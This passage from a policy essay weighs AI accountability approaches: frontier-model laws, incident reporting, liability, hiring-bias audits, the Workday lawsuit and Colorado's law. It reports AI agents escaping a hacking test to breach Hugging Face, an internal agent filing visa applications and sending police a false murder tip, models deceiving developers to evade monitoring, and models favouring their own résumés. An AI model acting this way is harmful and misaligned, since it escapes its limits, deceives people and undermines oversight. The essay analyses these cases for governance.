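Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Werbach had written that if the bill failed, it was "hard to see another measure gaining sufficient support". He was too pessimistic, because Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in autumn 2025 (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, *Scaling Laws*, 2025), though it required much less than SB 1047.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and follow them, and it protects whistleblowers. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, written shortly before the bill passed, explains how legislators weakened it. The bill dropped SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm. Legislators also removed an early draft's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million a year to $500 million, which exempted all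 but the largest companies.

SB 53 only partly meets Werbach's definition of accountability. It gives developers obligations and sets consequences for breaking them, but provides little means of evaluation. Each company writes the policy the state will judge it against, and Transformer expected enforcement to depend heavily on insiders willing to speak up. The law still improves on voluntary promises, because ignoring a published policy is now illegal. Courts may also use the published policies to decide what counts as reasonable care.

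New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have since joined SB 53 in requiring frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Buie-Moltz reports in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that members of Congress introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to be able to shut them down and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act includes the independent audits that California dropped.

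Werbach returned to the subject on 7 October 2026 in *AI Safety Has Reached a Critical Point*, a 12-minute Knowledge at Wharton podcast. The school says the podcast explains AI's growing risks and why government regulation "may be necessary to keep frontier AI in check". This is the school's wording, and it does not show that Werbach supports a particular law or accepts any estimate of the risk. Still, the title is more urgent than his 2024 posts. His Wharton colleague Walther (2026) had been blunter the week before, arguing in *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone* that humanity can't rely on a handful of companies to prevent a disaster.

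### Whether a company can restrain itself

Werbach's business case for governance assumes that a company suffers when its AI fails. The safety position starts from cases where the company suffers only a small part of the harm. Suppose a developer could cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% by delaying a release for six months, but would lose its lead. The developer would bear the loss, while nearly all the benefit would go to other people. If a rival released a similar model in the meantime, much of that benefit would disappear. A well-run governance board might still choose to wait, but it would have to act against the company's commercial interest every time.

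In July 2026, outsiders learned that a frontier developer's controls had failed. On 16 July, Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. They had escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities, for which researchers had switched off some safeguards. One of the models involved was unreleased, so it had no customers who could have disciplined OpenAI over it.

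OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose the incident. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the definition of a critical safety incident that the three state laws share. Most of its categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena found it debatable whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be hardest to establish. Without a report, officials might not have enough information to determine whether the law required one.

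Even a mandatory report does not have to contain much more than a date and a short summary. In July, nobody outside the companies knew how OpenAI had detected the breach or how soon it had warned those affected. Outsiders learned more in August, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour.

The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and Hugging Face itself detected and stopped it, so the case does not show that a takeover is near. OpenAI's disclosure also counts in favour of voluntary governance. Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies hiding problems for fear of automatic punishment. But a company can disclose only what it has noticed. In October Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill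 in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. According to Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Anthropic told the governments involved months later, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its logs. The White House then ordered frontier companies to disclose such incidents immediately.

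California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleges the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. These are allegations, but a court is a forum in the full sense because it can demand evidence and impose penalties. OpenAI's own governance could not have given an outsider that power. But the suit came four months after the incident, which is a long time if Christiano is right about how fast AI could improve.

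Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause shows the pressure of the race more clearly. Critics cited the decision in a November statement calling the company unsafe, The Next Web reported. A company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals and may not make anyone safer, so even a sincere developer has a reason to abandon such a promise. If every leading developer had made the same commitment and an outside body could enforce it, Anthropic would have given up much less by keeping it.

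In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for AI development to slow down (Huo, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) suspected that the two companies wanted public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. They may be right, but whatever the motive, a developer that wants everyone to slow down but keeps racing is poor evidence that a firm's own governance can restrain it.

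### Regulating uses instead

Two speakers on the policy panel at the Lab's February 2026 conference argued against regulating models at all. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, and Alex Engler, who directs Penn's Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy, wanted rules for particular uses such as hiring, housing and insurance. According to Wharton, Chilson compared AI to a hammer, saying that nobody requires manufacturers to make hammers that can't hurt people, because such hammers would be bad at driving nails. Engler preferred rules for each use because the risks differ so much between, say, property valuation and college admissions. He also thought the European Union had been hasty in adding provisions on large models to its AI Act after ChatGPT appeared.

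Chilson and Engler are right about the drugstore, because a rule about facial recognition in shops can set how accurate the system must be and what staff may do after a match, while regulators writing rules for model developers can't foresee every shop. But the hammer is a poor comparison for the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone using them for that purpose. The agents were still in testing, so a law about hiring or insurance would not have applied to them. Regulators could treat dangerous internal testing as a use and write rules for it, much as they do for laboratories that handle pathogens. Such rules would fall on the same few developers whose models Chilson and Engler don't want regulated.

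### Liability and insurance

Another way to influence developers is to make them pay for the harm they cause. In 2024 Werbach wanted liability to complement rules like SB 1047's, because the prospect of paying damages encourages companies to invest in safety. By October 2026 a stricter version, strict liability, was gaining support. It makes a company pay even if it took every reasonable precaution, as the owner of a tiger does in many places when the animal hurts someone. This would avoid arguments about what counts as reasonable care in an industry where companies are racing each other. But Kahn warns that strict liability might not work and could discourage open models.

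Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, addressed the weaknesses of this approach at the February conference. His paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draws lessons from cybersecurity, according to the programme for the Wharton Accountable AI Lab's *Accountable AI Research Conference* (2026).

One limit of liability in a catastrophe is that a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer worth $100 billion has no more to lose from causing $1 trillion of damage than from causing $100 billion. Safety advocates worry about damage beyond that point, where the threat of a lawsuit no longer grows. After the worst outcome Christiano describes, there might be no court to hear the case. Insurance can add some money and some scrutiny, since an insurer may inspect a company before covering it. But insurers set prices largely from past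 losses, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to work from.

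## Discrimination and the civil-rights position

American courts have decades of experience with discrimination, but not with AI catastrophes. Civil-rights groups want people to have enforceable rights when AI helps decide whether they get a job, a home or a loan, or whether the police stop them. These include the rights to know that AI was involved, get an explanation, contest the result and obtain redress. The AI Civil Rights Act, a federal bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2024 with the support of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, would have required independent evaluations of such systems and let individuals sue, but it did not pass.

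These groups would also ban some uses outright. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has campaigned for years to stop police from using facial recognition. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, called for a ban on emotion recognition in important decisions about people's lives. More broadly, AI Now argues that an employer or landlord picks the system, and the applicant has to accept it to have any chance of the job or the flat.

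### Whose problem is a biased system?

Werbach agrees with much of this. In *What is Accountable AI?* he credits researchers on algorithmic bias, including Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. He also credits Safiya Noble and Ruha Benjamin, who write about racism in search engines and other technology. When he listed AI's failures for The Inquirer in June 2024, he put bias by race and gender first.

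In the same interview, the interviewer asked Werbach what risks AI tools pose and how businesses can protect themselves. He raised the case of a rejected job applicant who challenges the decision, and asked, "How do you explain that 'the AI told me to'?" He treated the challenge as part of the technical difficulty of explaining AI. On this view the employer has a problem because somebody may demand an explanation, whereas a civil-rights lawyer would say the applicant has been wronged even if she never finds out.

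The difference has little practical effect when bias costs the company money. But if an employer gets 500 applications for one job and its software wrongly rejects 100 qualified people, the employer can still hire somebody good and will probably never notice the mistake. Most of those 100 people are not its customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

Werbach's definition of accountability serves these applicants better than his business case does, because it includes obligations to "others", not just customers. Judging by his texts, he would reply that law is one form of accountability among several, and that he wants new AI legislation too. Civil-rights groups could agree and still put the law first, because a right to sue is most useful against employers that lack the conscience and internal rules that would otherwise help applicants.

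### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers and agencies must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025), a study led by ACLU researchers, explains how to calculate an "impact ratio". If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a ratio of 0.8. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of a discriminatory effect. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although doing so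 would give any future plaintiff useful evidence.

Wright and colleagues, whose study Gerchick and colleagues discuss, had students check 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices for applicants. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and an outsider usually can't check. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

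By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but not all such software falls under the law, so the compliance rate is unknown. The city kept no public collection of the audits, and some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

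Many of the audits would not have told an applicant much anyway. Most reported no ratios below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, but Gerchick and colleagues show that missing demographic data could hide violations. Suppose an audit reports that a tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. If another 100 women did not state their sex and 20 of them advanced, the real ratio would be 0.65.

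For tools that score candidates, the audits report what share of each group scored above the median, which is a poor measure of bias when an employer interviews only the top ten. The audits also leave out age and disability.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's team found 17 in the same group. The comptroller's own bulletin, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that applicants often do not know AI is screening them. Relying on their complaints is therefore a poor way to enforce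 the law.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department generally. It is too early to know whether that will extend to hiring software.

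Local Law 144 required employers to have an independent auditor measure bias and made a regulator responsible for enforcement, which is most of what Werbach's definition requires. The law still achieved little in its first two years because employers could decide that it did not apply to them, and the regulator rarely caught those who were wrong.

### Suing the company that made the software

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to handle job applications, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

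Workday was not the employer for any of those jobs, so the court first had to decide whether a software vendor could be liable. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that it could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed applicant screening over to its software. The ruling let the case proceed but did not find that Workday had discriminated. In June 2026 a judge also refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

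Workday and the applicants are now disputing whether the applicants can sue as a group. Judge Lin provisionally allowed this for the age claim in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to reverse that decision and to reject nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each employer chooses which features to switch on and that recruiters decide whom to reject. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

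Some of Workday's arguments are strong. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contains no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. Comparing how often the two sets of employers rejected older applicants would be much more informative.

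Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. That may be true, but applicants have no way of knowing whether it scored them. If each person must prove that AI scored them before joining the case, employers that tell applicants nothing will be harder to sue. Civil-rights groups ask for notice partly for this reason.

The case also shows why liability for vendors matters. A recruiter and a software vendor can each blame the other, and if only one of them can be held liable, the other has little reason to look for bias.

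### Unequal effects without intent

Software has no intentions, so many claims about biased AI depend on disparate impact, a rule that makes some practices illegal because of their unequal effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. In a typical case about race or sex, workers first have to show that a hiring practice screens out one group disproportionately. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer shows this, the workers can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked equally well for the employer.

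Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing this rule. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give it the lowest priority the law allowed, and later that year the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close complaints based on it. The order could not repeal the rule for employment, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. Workers can still sue, but they have to pay for the case and gather evidence without the commission's help.

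This weakens Werbach's argument that existing laws cover much of AI. His example from 2024 was the tutoring company whose software excluded applicants over 55. An explicit age cut-off is intentional discrimination, so the commission could still pursue that company. It is much less likely to pursue one whose software learned to mark applicants down for a résumé detail that is common among older applicants.

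### When AI prefers its own writing

Discrimination law may not reach every unfair screening tool. Jiannan Xu, a doctoral candidate at the University of Maryland, was on the programme of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab's February 2026 conference with a paper about one such case. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu and co-authors had language models write equivalent versions of human-written résumés and then evaluate both. The models systematically favoured their own versions, even when the researchers controlled for quality, and larger models did so more strongly.

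The researchers then simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. Real hiring may differ from the simulations, since an employer may use several tools and a human recruiter, but the effect is large enough that an employer using a language model to rank résumés should check for it.

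People who write their own résumés are not a protected group. They might have a claim if, for example, older applicants used AI less often, but someone would have to prove that. A New York audit would miss the problem unless the problem also made results differ by race or sex.

Werbach's approach works better here, because an employer that rejects good candidates for writing their own résumés is hurting itself. It can test for the problem cheaply by submitting two versions of a résumé with the same qualifications. The researchers found that simple changes could cut the bias by more than half.

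### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's new AI law would help such an applicant because the rights it grants do not depend on belonging to a protected group. The state's earlier AI act, passed in 2024, was closer to Werbach's kind of governance. It required companies to manage risks and assess their systems' impact, which businesses thought too broad and prescriptive, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

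Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, disliked the act too. In a speech published as *Towards Effective AI Governance* (2025), he said it burdened small companies whose software posed little risk. He also pointed out that discrimination does not require AI, citing Citigroup, whose simpler tools discriminated against Armenian American credit applicants because of their surnames. He favoured telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge the results.

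The 2024 act never took effect. After a federal court challenge, Weiser said he would not enforce it while the state prepared a replacement (Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It would not have helped the shoppers whom Rite Aid's system misidentified. A company must tell people if AI will materially influence a covered decision. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what the AI did. They can then correct wrong information and ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to overrule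 the result and "does not default to the system output".

The company must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is a large exception. An employer that has rejected 5,000 people for one job will probably say that reviewing them all is not commercially reasonable.

The law also addresses the dispute between vendors and employers by having the court divide fault between the developer and the deployer in discrimination cases under state law. The developer is liable only if the customer used the system as intended. Neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

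Enforcement is weaker. An applicant who never gets an explanation cannot sue for one, although she can still sue for discrimination under older laws. Only the attorney general can enforce the new rights, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would take two fifths of one employee's time.

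Business and privacy groups are both dissatisfied with the draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least another 12 months. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding. In October, the privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

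California's new rules start on the same day. They generally require a business to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only to systems that substantially replace human judgment. They don't cover an employer whose recruiters properly review each recommendation. Colorado's law can still apply to that employer, because it covers software that merely ranks or scores candidates if the result affects the decision.

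Colorado gave up a useful way to detect discrimination when it dropped the impact assessments. A woman can learn from an explanation why an employer rejected her, but someone has to compare the groups to find out whether the software rejects women more often than men. New York requires that comparison but gives her no right to an explanation, and Colorado will soon do the opposite.
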